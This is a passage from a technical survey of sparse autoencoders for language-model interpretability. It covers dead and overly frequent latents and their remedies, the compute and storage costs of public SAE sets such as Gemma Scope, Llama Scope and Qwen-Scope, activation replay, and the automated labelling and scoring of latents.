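It is not clear that ghost gradients help for the intended reason. A month later, Tom Conerly reported on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that a bug had made the code treat every latent as dead at the start of training. The bug improved the training loss. The team has since revised its views on the method.

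**Starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder** makes each latent begin by detecting the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction, as in the worked example. This may help because, if the two directions were unrelated, an active latent would at first add something irrelevant, and training would tend to reduce its strength. The two matrices can diverge during training. McDougall and colleagues also started their Gemma 3 SAEs this way.

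**An auxiliary loss, AuxK.** Gao and colleagues give dead latents a task of their own, which is to reconstruct whatever the rest of the SAE missed:

1. Flag each latent that has been inactive for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error of the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the flagged latents with the largest values on this token, typically 512 of them, and use them to build an estimate ê of that error.
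4. Add ‖e − ê‖², multiplied by a small constant such as 1/32, to the loss.

The AuxK loss adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses values the encoder has already calculated. In tests on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues attributed most of the reduction in dead latents to the combination of AuxK and initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

AuxK has worked well on some other models. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Gemini. With k at 64, AuxK cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38. Raising k from 64 to 256 without AuxK also cut the share of dead latents, from 29% to 4%.

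Dead latents are harder to revive in very sparse SAEs. MacMillan and Ouellette used AuxK throughout, but SAEs with a low k took much longer to recover their dead latents, especially in large dictionaries, and some never fully recovered them. *SynthSAEBench* also found more dead latents at low L0 despite an auxiliary loss, particularly in Matryoshka SAEs.

### How a constant offset can decide which latents live

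These remedies address latents that die during training. But Simon and colleagues found that in some models most latents are dead before training begins. They trained SAEs with the same design and settings on language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

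The layers with many dead latents had a few coordinates that were large and nearly constant on every input, like the extra 100 in the example above. Let wᵢ be latent i's encoder weights, initially a random direction of length one, and let μ be the mean activation. If the SAE's offsets start at zero, the encoder's value has two parts:

zᵢ = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input and the second varies. What matters is their relative size, which Simon and colleagues measure as

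γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. In d dimensions, the constant parts of different latents are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. For any one latent, the varying part has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.

Over N inputs, the varying part should rise to about C standard deviations at most, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. A latent whose constant part is further below zero than that is always negative. The expected share of such latents is

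P(always negative) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the formula applies to models of any size. For a TopK SAE with n latents, a latent must also rank among the k largest values at least once. When γ is large, the constant parts largely fix the ranking, and the share of latents that never make the top k is

P(never in the top k) ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

Take γ = 15, k = 64 and n = 8,192. Then C/γ is 0.284 and t is 2.42, so the shares are Φ(−0.284) = 38.8% and Φ(2.13) = 98.4%. The second figure includes the first, because a latent that is always negative can't make the top k either. About 3,200 latents are always negative, another 4,900 are sometimes positive but never rank high enough, and only about 135 can ever activate. Other ratios give:

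| γ | Always negative | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% |
| 50 | 47% | 99.0% |
| no limit | 50% | 99.2% |

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of latents that were dead at the start of training, across 454 model-layer combinations. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents that were always negative and 0.89 for those that never entered the top k. For AlphaFold3, where γ was about 15, 98% of latents were dead at the start, as the formula predicts.

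The formula overestimates death when activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution. In one ESM3 layer, the varying part typically reached 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to activate some latents that the formula counts as dead. Measuring γ also requires first rescaling inputs to a common size. Without this step, the relationship between γ and death reversed across the layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B.

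A large offset cannot be the whole explanation for dead latents in language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model in their main comparison, though the largest were far smaller than Claude or GPT-4. Gao and colleagues started their decoder offset near the centre of the activations, yet up to 90% of latents still died without the other remedies. The theory is better at explaining why settings that work on one model fail on another.

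### Why training is slow to fix it

The constant part disappears once the SAE's learned offset, b_dec, reaches the mean. Simon and colleagues tracked this process on artificial data, where they could set γ directly.

Latents that were positive but ranked too low for the top k came back fairly quickly, most of them within about 200,000 steps at γ = 20, because the active latents weakened. Latents that were always negative could return only as b_dec moved towards the mean, and freezing b_dec left them permanently dead.

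With γ at 5 or below, b_dec moved about 99% of the way to the mean in 200,000 steps. In 2 million steps, it moved only about 90% of the way with γ at 20, and 50% to 70% with γ at 30 or more. With γ at 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead at the end.

b_dec learns so slowly for two reasons. The gradient for an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so large inputs speed up learning in the active latents but not in b_dec. These latents then learn to reconstruct the mean themselves, which removes most of the error that would otherwise move b_dec. With everything else frozen, b_dec came within about 1% of the mean in 120,000 steps, but in normal training it got only 87% of the way there in 1 million.

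Both γ and the absolute size of the mean therefore matter. One ESM3 layer had about the same γ as AlphaFold3, and both started with about 98% of latents dead. But AlphaFold3's mean was about 160 times larger. After equal training, 98% of its latents were still dead, compared with 83% for ESM3.

AuxK can't solve this problem because it applies a ReLU before reconstructing the error, so latents that are always negative still get no gradient. It also doesn't make b_dec learn faster. At moderate γ, AuxK stops more latents from dying by helping to keep active latents positive as they weaken. At γ of 30 or more, it helps much less because most negative latents have been negative from the start.

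*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) ran into the same limitation and changed the auxiliary step, but not the main TopK step, so that negative values also produce a training signal. In a small artificial test, the ordinary auxiliary step gave no gradient to latents with negative values.

### Subtracting the mean

The simplest solution is to set b_dec to the mean before training starts. In the worked example, subtracting (100, 0) from (103, 5) restores the original values of 3, 5, 5.8 and 0.6, so the offset no longer gives any latent an advantage. This adds no computation to each training step, because the SAE already subtracts b_dec.

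Simon and colleagues found that this reduced the share of AlphaFold3 latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none when the SAE started from the mean.

Centring also made the latents more useful, and it did more for this model than making the dictionary four times wider. Of 187 known biological concepts, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100, meaning that at least one latent could identify the concept well. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents captured only 73.

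A few extreme inputs can pull the mean away from typical activations. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, subtracting the mean raised the share of latents dead at the start from 55% to 89%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced that share to zero. Extreme inputs affect the geometric median less because it minimizes plain distances, while the mean minimizes squared ones. Simon and colleagues recommend subtracting the geometric median by default.

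Researchers have used centring inconsistently. Bricken and colleagues used it in 2023, but later Anthropic work left it out. A January 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread instead sets each latent's encoder offset so that about 10,000 latents are active per input at the start of training. In a dictionary of 1 million, each latent is then active on about 1% of inputs. McDougall and colleagues started both offsets at zero for Gemma 3, which was not among the models Simon and colleagues studied. Measuring γ takes one pass over a sample of activations, so developers can check a new model before starting a full training run.

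### When activations vary in only a few directions

Centring still left most latents dead on the genomic model Evo1, 73% at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Four of the 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by variance) accounted for 99% of the variance at this layer. Latents aligned with those four had much larger values than the rest, so they took nearly all the places in the top k.

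Simon and colleagues solved this by whitening the activations, which rescales them to vary equally in every principal direction. After whitening, no latents were dead at the start in any model they tested. But whitening also changes the goal of training, because the SAE must reconstruct directions that originally varied very little as accurately as the main ones, even though they may contain less structure worth finding.

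They suggest whitening when the effective rank, which measures how many directions the variation is spread over, is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. This threshold is only a rough guide, since three models below it had fewer than 3% dead latents after centring alone.

Language models have a milder version of this problem in the outputs of their attention blocks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions there, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. (They calculate effective rank differently, so these percentages are not comparable with the 2% threshold.) They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on several layers of Llama 3.1 8B:

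| Site | Effective rank, out of 4,096 | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 94% | 65% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 17% | 0.02% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 87% | 37% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 61% | 0.4% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 79% | 53% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 1% | 0.07% |

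Attention outputs had more dead latents in every comparison, but effective rank can't be the only cause. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 had almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32, 61% of latents were dead at layer 15 and 1% at layer 23. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a strong correlation but have not worked out the mechanism.

Their remedy projects every latent's random starting direction onto the space spanned by the principal components with the most variation, 768 in most of their experiments, and leaves the activations unchanged. On attention outputs at layer 15, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, this reduced the number of dead latents from about 16,000 to 4, while AuxK reduced it to 55. The method made little difference in the residual stream. Simon and colleagues found that it helped little in extreme cases such as Evo1 unless nearly all latents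 started in the same one or two dimensions.

At 1 million latents, Wang and colleagues also had to replace the Adam optimiser with SparseAdam. Adam bases its updates on running averages of past gradients, which become out of date while a latent is inactive. If the latent then activates briefly, Adam may make a disproportionately large change that switches it off again. SparseAdam updates the averages and weights only where the gradient is not zero. Together, the new starting directions and SparseAdam reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

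Latents that are active at the start of training can also die later. Simon and colleagues found that a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of latents in one centred ReLU SAE, even though none were dead at first. Learning rates that are too high can have a similar effect.

### Latents that are active too often

Some latents have the opposite problem and are active on a large share of tokens. A constant offset can cause both problems at once. In the worked example, it made latent 1 always active and left the others dead.

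Gao and colleagues found the same few frequent latents in many of their SAEs for GPT-2 small. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in a passage, while another, active on about 35%, was stronger near the beginning. A third responded most strongly to the first token and a fourth to repetitive text, but most of their weaker activations made no sense. Some frequent latents also had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues suspect these pairs are a training failure, in which one latent cancels the other's unwanted activations.

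McDougall and colleagues discouraged frequent latents directly in their SAEs for Gemma 3. Their main sparsity penalty is

λ(2/L*)(L0(x) − L*)²

where L0(x) is the number of latents active on a token and L* is the target. This controls the total but allows a few latents to be active almost all the time. They therefore added a second penalty on latents with a high frequency, meaning the share of tokens in a batch on which a latent is active. Average L0 is the sum of these frequencies, so the straight-through estimator that trains the JumpReLU thresholds can also supply gradients for this penalty. With a strong version of it, no latent in their residual-stream SAEs was active on more than 10% of tokens.

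How much this improves the dictionary is less clear. In Gemma 3 1B, frequent latents were only slightly less interpretable than rare ones. Some information, such as position in the text, is also present on every token. An SAE that can't use a frequent latent for this information has to divide it among rarer latents or leave it out of the reconstruction.

### A live latent can still be useless

Keeping a latent active does not guarantee that it contributes much. On attention outputs at layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues' initialization method left 5,308 of 32,768 latents dead, while AuxK left 98. Yet the initialization method had the lower reconstruction error, 0.289 compared with 0.298. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their largest dictionaries and concluded that the latents AuxK revives add little to the reconstruction.

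An SAE can also avoid dead latents by giving up sparsity. When Simon and colleagues trained centred JumpReLU SAEs on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, none of the latents were dead, but more than 640 were active at once instead of the intended 64. In ESM3, rescaling each activation to a standard size reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer biological concepts than the one trained without rescaling.

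## What does it take to train a full set for one new model?

Researchers who want to follow a concept from layer to layer need a dictionary for each layer. They also don't know the best width or L0 in advance, so they train several SAEs at most sites. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the first large public set, for Google's Gemma 2 models. The set has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs if versions that differ only in sparsity are counted separately.

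### Choosing the sites

Gemma Scope covers the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). That makes 204 sites, each with SAEs of at least two widths. For the 27B version, the team trained SAEs at only three layers.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, added a transcoder at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths, with about 21 million latents in total. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven Qwen models, but only the residual stream. Its release table implies 544 SAEs with about 37 million latents in total.

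Sets trained with less compute usually cover fewer sites. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which used 14 GPUs, covers three sites in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but only the residual stream in the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B.

### Collecting and storing activations

The next step is to run billions of tokens of text through the subject model and record its activations. Google used text similar to Gemma's training data, while He and colleagues had to use a public dataset. Both teams left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

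Activations take up far more space than text. By He and colleagues' count, a token of text needs 2 bytes, while its activation at one site in Llama 3.1 8B needs about 8,000, or 4,096 times as much. Lieberum and colleagues kept each number at 32-bit precision. Gemma 2 9B has activations of 3,584 numbers in the residual stream, so 8 billion of them need

8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

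or roughly 100 tebibytes (TiB) for a single site. All the sites in the 2B and 9B models needed about 17 pebibytes (PiB, 1,024 TiB each), and the total for the project was about 20.

Activations from the same document resemble each other, so training on them in their original order would give the SAE long runs of similar examples. Lieberum and colleagues at Google therefore shuffled the activations in groups of about a million. They suspect that a perfect shuffle would not help much more, but they did not test this.

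The disks must also be fast, because an SAE is small and finishes each training step quickly. One SAE for Gemma 2 9B can read more than a gibibyte of data per second. Google put shared servers between the disks and the training jobs so that one read could supply several SAEs for the same site.

Google could have avoided this storage by generating the activations again for each SAE, but that would have taken much more compute. Running a token through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 18 billion for Gemma 2 9B. Training an SAE takes about six operations per weight for each token. An SAE with 131,072 latents for this model has about 940 million weights, so that comes to about 5.6 billion operations. Generating activations at the last layer would therefore take about three times as much compute as training the SAE on them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations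 for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them once more.

He and colleagues lacked that much storage, so they generated activations during training instead. They filled a temporary buffer with activations, shuffled it, trained on half of it and then refilled it. With this method, a single Nvidia A100 GPU is enough to train SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model. But a second SAE of a different width at the same site requires generating the same activations again. Generating activations as needed therefore makes sense for training a few SAEs with known settings, while storing them is better for trying many settings.

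### Training and testing the grid

Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the activations at each site to a common average size, which let them use the same learning rate everywhere. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with 1 million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations. At that speed, training on 8 billion activations takes about a day. Gemma 2 9B has 126 sites, so training one SAE of this width at each would occupy those eight chips for about four months, and each extra sparsity setting would add another four months.

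For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained a coarse grid of SAEs at every layer and a finer one at four layers. The finer grid repeats one combination of width and L0 with different random seeds, so users can check which latents reappear. The team also briefly trained a few finished SAEs to minimise the usual error plus the difference between Gemma's normal predictions and those it makes from the reconstruction. This should favour latents that affect the model's output.

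Basic testing takes little compute compared with training. Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction and the rise in Gemma 2's loss on about 2 million tokens per SAE, though labelling the latents is additional work. Each new set needs its own tests because the results vary by model. In Gemma 2, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the loss more than replacing an MLP or attention output. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Qwen3, attention-output SAEs preserved performance least well.

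### What the public sets cost

| Release | Subject models | Size of the set | Time since the model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | over 400 SAEs, over 30 million latents | about 1 month (9B) |
| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 SAEs and transcoders, 21 million latents | 3 months |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes | over 1 trillion parameters | 9 months |
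| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 544 SAEs, 37 million latents | about 12 months (Qwen3) |

These delays show that users of a new open model may wait most of a year for a full set. They don't measure how long the work took, because Google's researchers could use Gemma before the public could, and any team may start late. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation describes sets for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. For the newer Gemma 4, Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers a dictionary with about 131,000 latents for one layer of the 31B model.

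According to Google DeepMind's announcement, training the first set, *Gemma Scope* (2024), took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. The compute for Gemma 2 9B excludes what was used to run the larger model whose predictions it learned to imitate. Lieberum and colleagues put the same Gemma Scope total at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Both percentages come to roughly 6 × 10²² operations.

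Running 8 billion tokens through the 9B model takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1% of that total, and a single pass can supply activations for every site. Most of the compute must therefore have gone into training the SAEs. Sharing stored activations avoids a large amount of extra compute, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for that training.

McDougall and colleagues report that Gemma Scope 2 needed about 110 petabytes of storage and has over 1 trillion trained parameters. The first Gemma Scope needed about a fifth of the storage, roughly 22 petabytes, and has hundreds of billions of parameters.

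### How many latents does Gemma 3 27B have?

The release table for Gemma Scope 2 makes it possible to count the latents for its largest model. The finer grid covers layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, which are 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through a model with 62 layers. At every layer, the table lists SAEs at three sites, with widths of 16k and 256k (16,384 and 262,144 latents) and target L0 values of 10 and 100. If the team trained every combination, the base model has 62 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 744 of these SAEs, and their latents number

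62 × 3 × (16,384 + 262,144) × 2 = 103,612,416

or about 104 million. This is more than three times the total for the whole of the first Gemma Scope. The count leaves out the finer grid, the transcoders and a matching set for the chat version of the model, whose SAEs the team started from those for the base model. Many of the 104 million latents surely represent the same concepts, because the SAEs at one site differ only in width and sparsity, and features persist across layers.

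Each of these latents has about 10,000 parameters, so the 744 SAEs alone would have about 1 trillion. The announced total for all five models is "over 1 trillion", so either that is a very loose lower bound or the team did not train every combination in the table.

### Models that span several layers

A crosscoder reads several layers and represents them with one shared set of latents, so it doesn't have to learn the same feature again at each layer. In McDougall and colleagues' version, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones it covers. A cross-layer transcoder does something similar for MLPs, predicting their outputs from their inputs across the model.

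The extra cost comes from the decoder, because each latent needs a separate direction for every layer it writes to. Suppose each of L layers contributes m latents. A latent that starts in the first layer needs L directions, one in the second needs L − 1, and so on, for a total of

m × L(L + 1)/2

Separate SAEs would need only mL decoder directions. The shared model has 13.5 times as many for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B, and would have 31.5 times as many for the 62 layers of the 27B model. If the code multiplies out the whole decoder, compute also grows as the square of the number of layers.

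McDougall and colleagues kept compute roughly proportional to the number of layers by using a version of Gao and colleagues' code that skips inactive latents. They still had to store the weights and divide them among many chips. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models and limited their crosscoders to four layers of each model.

The team also saved time by building these models from finished single-layer SAEs. They worked through the layers in order, and each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers, because simply joining the SAEs would have included many near-copies of the same latent. The directions of the chosen latents changed only moderately during further training, so the single-layer SAEs had already learned much of what the larger model needed.

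### Starting from the layer next door

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so one layer's SAE might be a good starting point for the next. *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. They first trained an SAE for each layer from scratch on 1 billion tokens. Without further training, these SAEs worked only partly on neighbouring layers, and better on the layer before than on the one after.

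The team then continued training each SAE on a neighbour's activations. After 100 million tokens, these SAEs reconstructed about as well as those trained from scratch, and sometimes better. This cut total training steps by 42% when SAEs started from the layer before and by 46% when they started from the layer after. The saving is close to half because every second layer still needs an SAE trained from scratch. If the others need a tenth of the data, the total falls to (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55% of the original.

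With this method, many latents, especially the most interpretable ones, kept the meaning they had in the original SAE. Ghilardi and colleagues worry that this could prevent an SAE from finding features specific to its new layer. But the latents also keep their index numbers, which makes it easy to follow a concept from one layer to the next. The team found no significant difference in how interpretable people judged the latents to be, but tested only one small model.

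### Replaying a limited store

An SAE can also train on the same stored activations several times. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) distinguish the number of unique activations in the store, U, from the total number the SAE trains on, counting repeats, N, so the SAE makes N/U passes through the store.

Replay trains an SAE further on features that are in the store but cannot add missing ones. If a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens and the tokens are independent, the chance that a store of U tokens lacks it is (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has a 14% chance of being missing from a store of 20 million tokens. A store of 1.28 billion would contain about 128 examples of it.

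Koriagin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with k set to 32. They combined four widths, three training lengths (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations) and eight store sizes, from 1/128 of the training length to all of it, for 96 runs in total. Explained variance rose quickly as small stores grew, then levelled off. The team recommends the smallest store whose explained variance is within 0.005 of the best for that width and length. For the longest runs, this gives:

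| Latents | Best explained variance | Activations to store | Passes | Space needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 153 GiB |
| 32k | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64k | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128k | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB, so replay cuts storage by a factor of 8 to 64. At every width, the recommended store has about 1,200 activations per latent. This fits the earlier finding on Claude that a dictionary with n working latents mostly includes concepts that occur at least once every n tokens. The rarest of those concepts would appear about 1,200 times in each store.

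The scaling law converts replayed activations into an equivalent number of fresh ones, N_eff. If R = N/U − 1 is the number of repeat passes, then

N_eff = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where R* controls how quickly repetition loses its value. When R is much smaller than R*, replayed activations are almost as good as fresh ones. When R is much larger, further passes add almost nothing. Explained variance then depends on N_eff and on the dictionary size D:

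EV = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N_eff^(−0.477)

R* = 103.3 D^(−0.526)

Here D is in thousands of latents and N_eff in millions of activations. R* is about 24 for the smallest dictionary and 8 for the largest, so wider dictionaries benefit less from repetition.

For the smallest dictionary, with a store of 20 million activations replayed until the total reaches 1.28 billion, R is 63 and N_eff is about 466 million. The law predicts an explained variance of 0.651, compared with 0.660 for only fresh activations. In the experiment, explained variance dropped by no more than 0.005, so the law slightly overestimates the drop here and would give a store size of 40 million. Its typical error across the 96 runs was 0.0048, about as large as the tolerance, so a short trial on the new model is a safer way to choose a store size than the law alone.

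The levelling-off also appeared at two other layers of Llama, in three Qwen3 models, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, though only at a width of 32k. The saving depends on the text and the tolerance. At that width, with 640 million training activations, it was 8-fold for mathematical text and 16-fold for Python code. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 reduced the saving for Python to 8-fold.

If about 1,200 activations per latent were also enough for Gemma 2 9B, Google could have trained its SAEs with 131,072 latents from 160 million stored activations instead of 8 billion, reducing storage per site from 100 TiB to about 2 TiB. Nobody has tested this, and Google's runs were several times longer than any in the experiment. Replaying stored activations would leave most of Gemma Scope's compute unchanged, because each SAE would still train on the full number of activations.

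Replay can save more compute for a team that would otherwise generate fresh activations throughout. By the same operation counts, it would reduce the total about ninefold for the 16k dictionary but only about twofold for the 128k one, where training the SAE takes up more of the compute. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

Explained variance is also a limited test of whether replay produces the same dictionary. As the store grew, automated interpretability scores stayed high and classification accuracy hardly changed, but feature absorption worsened at two of the three widths tested. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern for SAEs with 64k latents on Qwen3-8B. Increasing the data from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised loss recovered only from 0.984 to 0.989, while the absorption score rose from 0.026 to 0.12. The paper's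 subtitle is "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility". Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting in their main experiment only once, so their results can't show whether replay changes which latents reappear from one random seed to the next.

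## How are millions of latents labelled, and at what price?

A newly trained SAE is a list of numbered directions. Before anyone can search it for a concept, each latent needs a label, which is a short description of what it responds to. The SAEs for the base version of Gemma 3 27B have about 104 million latents, far too many for people to read, so language models write almost all the labels and also grade them. Writing a label costs a small fraction of a cent, but checking whether it is right costs much more.

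### Labelling by hand

A researcher usually starts on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows SAE latents with the texts that activate them. In the routine that *Automating interpretability with agents* (Parkhamchuk and Payne) describes, the researcher reads the texts with the strongest activations, then a sample of weaker ones, and checks which next tokens the latent makes more likely. The researcher then guesses what the latent represents, writes new sentences that should activate it and others that should not, and revises the guess if the latent doesn't activate as predicted.

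Texts that activate a latent less strongly matter because they account for more than 98% of activations and often look much noisier than the texts that activate it most. For one latent in Gemma 2 2B, the automated label was "The phrase 'so far'", while the human label also covered "thus far" and "to date".

Neither Parkhamchuk and Payne nor EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that had one person label 35 latents in 2024 for comparison with language models, reports how long it takes to label a latent by hand. The nearest figure is for neurons. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, estimate that another team needed about one researcher-day for a manual analysis that identified four important neurons in a small model. Even if each latent took only ten minutes, which is a guess, labelling 104 million would take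 about 17 million hours, or 8,700 years of full-time work for one person.

### The automated pipeline

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this work at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 write and score explanations of neurons in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the approach to SAEs and released it as a software library called Delphi. It works in four steps:

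1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the subject model and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active. Mark the active tokens and list their strengths.
3. Ask a language model, in their case Llama 3.1 70B, what the marked tokens have in common. Its short answer is the label.
4. Give the label to a language model along with new passages, and test whether it can predict where the latent is active.

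Some latents drop out at the first step. In a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of latents in an average layer never activated in the 10 million tokens, and another 15% activated at most 200 times. On a dataset closer to the SAE's training text, 1% never activated.

The choice of passages in the second step strongly affects the label. On average, random samples of a latent's active passages gave better labels than its strongest passages alone. One latent's strongest passages gave a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which was right for 74% of test passages. A random sample also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting label was right for 93%. But random samples can also hide a pattern. Another latent's strongest passages were clearly about food and leftovers, and that label scored 89%. The random sample led to a vague label about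 prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, barely better than guessing.

Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model, scored only slightly better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, though Paulo and colleagues had not tuned their prompts for Claude. Both models' labels were similar to labels written by a person.

### Six ways to score a label

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring, in which a language model reads the label of a neuron or latent and predicts how strongly it will activate on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths, so predictions of 0, 0, 8 and 0 for true values of 0, 0, 5 and 0 would score a perfect 1. The method needs a lot of text per latent, and researchers usually apply it only to passages where the latent is active.

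Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly separate active passages from inactive ones, because an SAE latent is inactive on almost all text. In detection, the scoring model is given a label and several passages and predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the label to predict whether the latent activates on the marked tokens.

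Two other tested methods score labels without requiring a model to give a judgement. Embedding scoring turns the label and the passages into vectors and checks whether the label is closer to the passages that activate the latent than to the others. Surprisal scoring checks whether a language model predicts the activating passages better when given the label.

To see how well the scores match human opinion, people rated 81 labels against about 700 passages:

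| Score | Input tokens for 100 passages | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 104,900 | 0.60 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not reported | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing is therefore both cheaper than simulation and closer to human judgement. The simulation figure depends on access to the model's probabilities for its input tokens, which the leading commercial providers don't offer. Without those probabilities, simulation needs about 500,000 input tokens.

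Across 800 labels, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but detection and simulation correlated at only 0.44. These two can disagree because detection tests a label on whole passages, while simulation tests it on individual tokens. One label, about verbs that connect a subject with further details, scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scoring model could match a marked "is" to the label. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because it gives too little information to identify which passages activate the latent.

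For the 131,000-latent SAE, the median automated label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about halfway between the 0.51 for randomly assigned labels and a perfect score.

Intervention scoring tests a label for what the latent does to the output. The subject model writes one text normally and another with the latent strengthened, and a second model judges how likely the label is after reading each:

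S = average of log p(label | altered text) − average of log p(label | normal text)

A very strong intervention can make the subject model repeat a few words, which are trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

### A label that is too broad

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test uses ten passages where the latent is active, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten where it is inactive. Recall is the share of active passages that the scoring model picks out. Precision is the share of the passages it picks out that are active.

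| Label | Inactive passages | Recall | Precision | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | random text | 10/10 | 10/10 | 100% |
| The word "stop" | "stop" in other uses | 10/10 | 10/20 | 50% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | "stop" in other uses | 6/10 | 6/6 | 80% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | "stop" in other uses | 10/10 | 10/10 | 100% |

Random passages rarely contain "stop", so the broad label passes the usual test perfectly. When the inactive passages include phrases such as "bus stop", the label does no better than guessing, although its recall is still 100%. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) reports that automated labels tend to be too broad, and recommends testing them on inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones.

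In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a latent in Qwen3-4B whose Neuronpedia label was about English negative contractions with "n't". The latent responded to "can't" but not at all to "won't" or "don't".

### The bill for 104 million latents

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated what it would cost to label 1.5 million latents from GPT-2. Dividing by 1.5 million gives a price per latent, which we can apply to Gemma 3 27B:

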